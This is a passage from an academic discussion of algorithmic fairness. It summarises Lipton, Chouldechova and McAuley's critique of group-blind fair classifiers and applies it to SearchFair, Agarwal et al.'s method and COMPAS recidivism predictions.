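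Leaving z out of the features has its own drawback. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, object to methods that use group membership in training but withhold it from the final classifier. In their hiring example, an employer selects on work experience and hires more men than women. A group-blind classifier trained for equal hiring rates favours long hair, which is irrelevant to the job but more common among women. It rejects some short-haired women whom the original classifier would have hired and accepts some long-haired men. Lipton and colleagues conclude that openly using different cut-offs for each group is more accurate and does less harm within each group.

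Their objection applies to SearchFair and to the method of Agarwal and colleagues as much as to covariance constraints, whenever z is not a feature. In the COMPAS data, such a method could narrow the gap by giving less weight to prior offences, which would change the predictions for both black and white defendants with long records. A designer should therefore also check whose decisions changed, because the gap between the groups can shrink even if the changes within each group are unreasonable.
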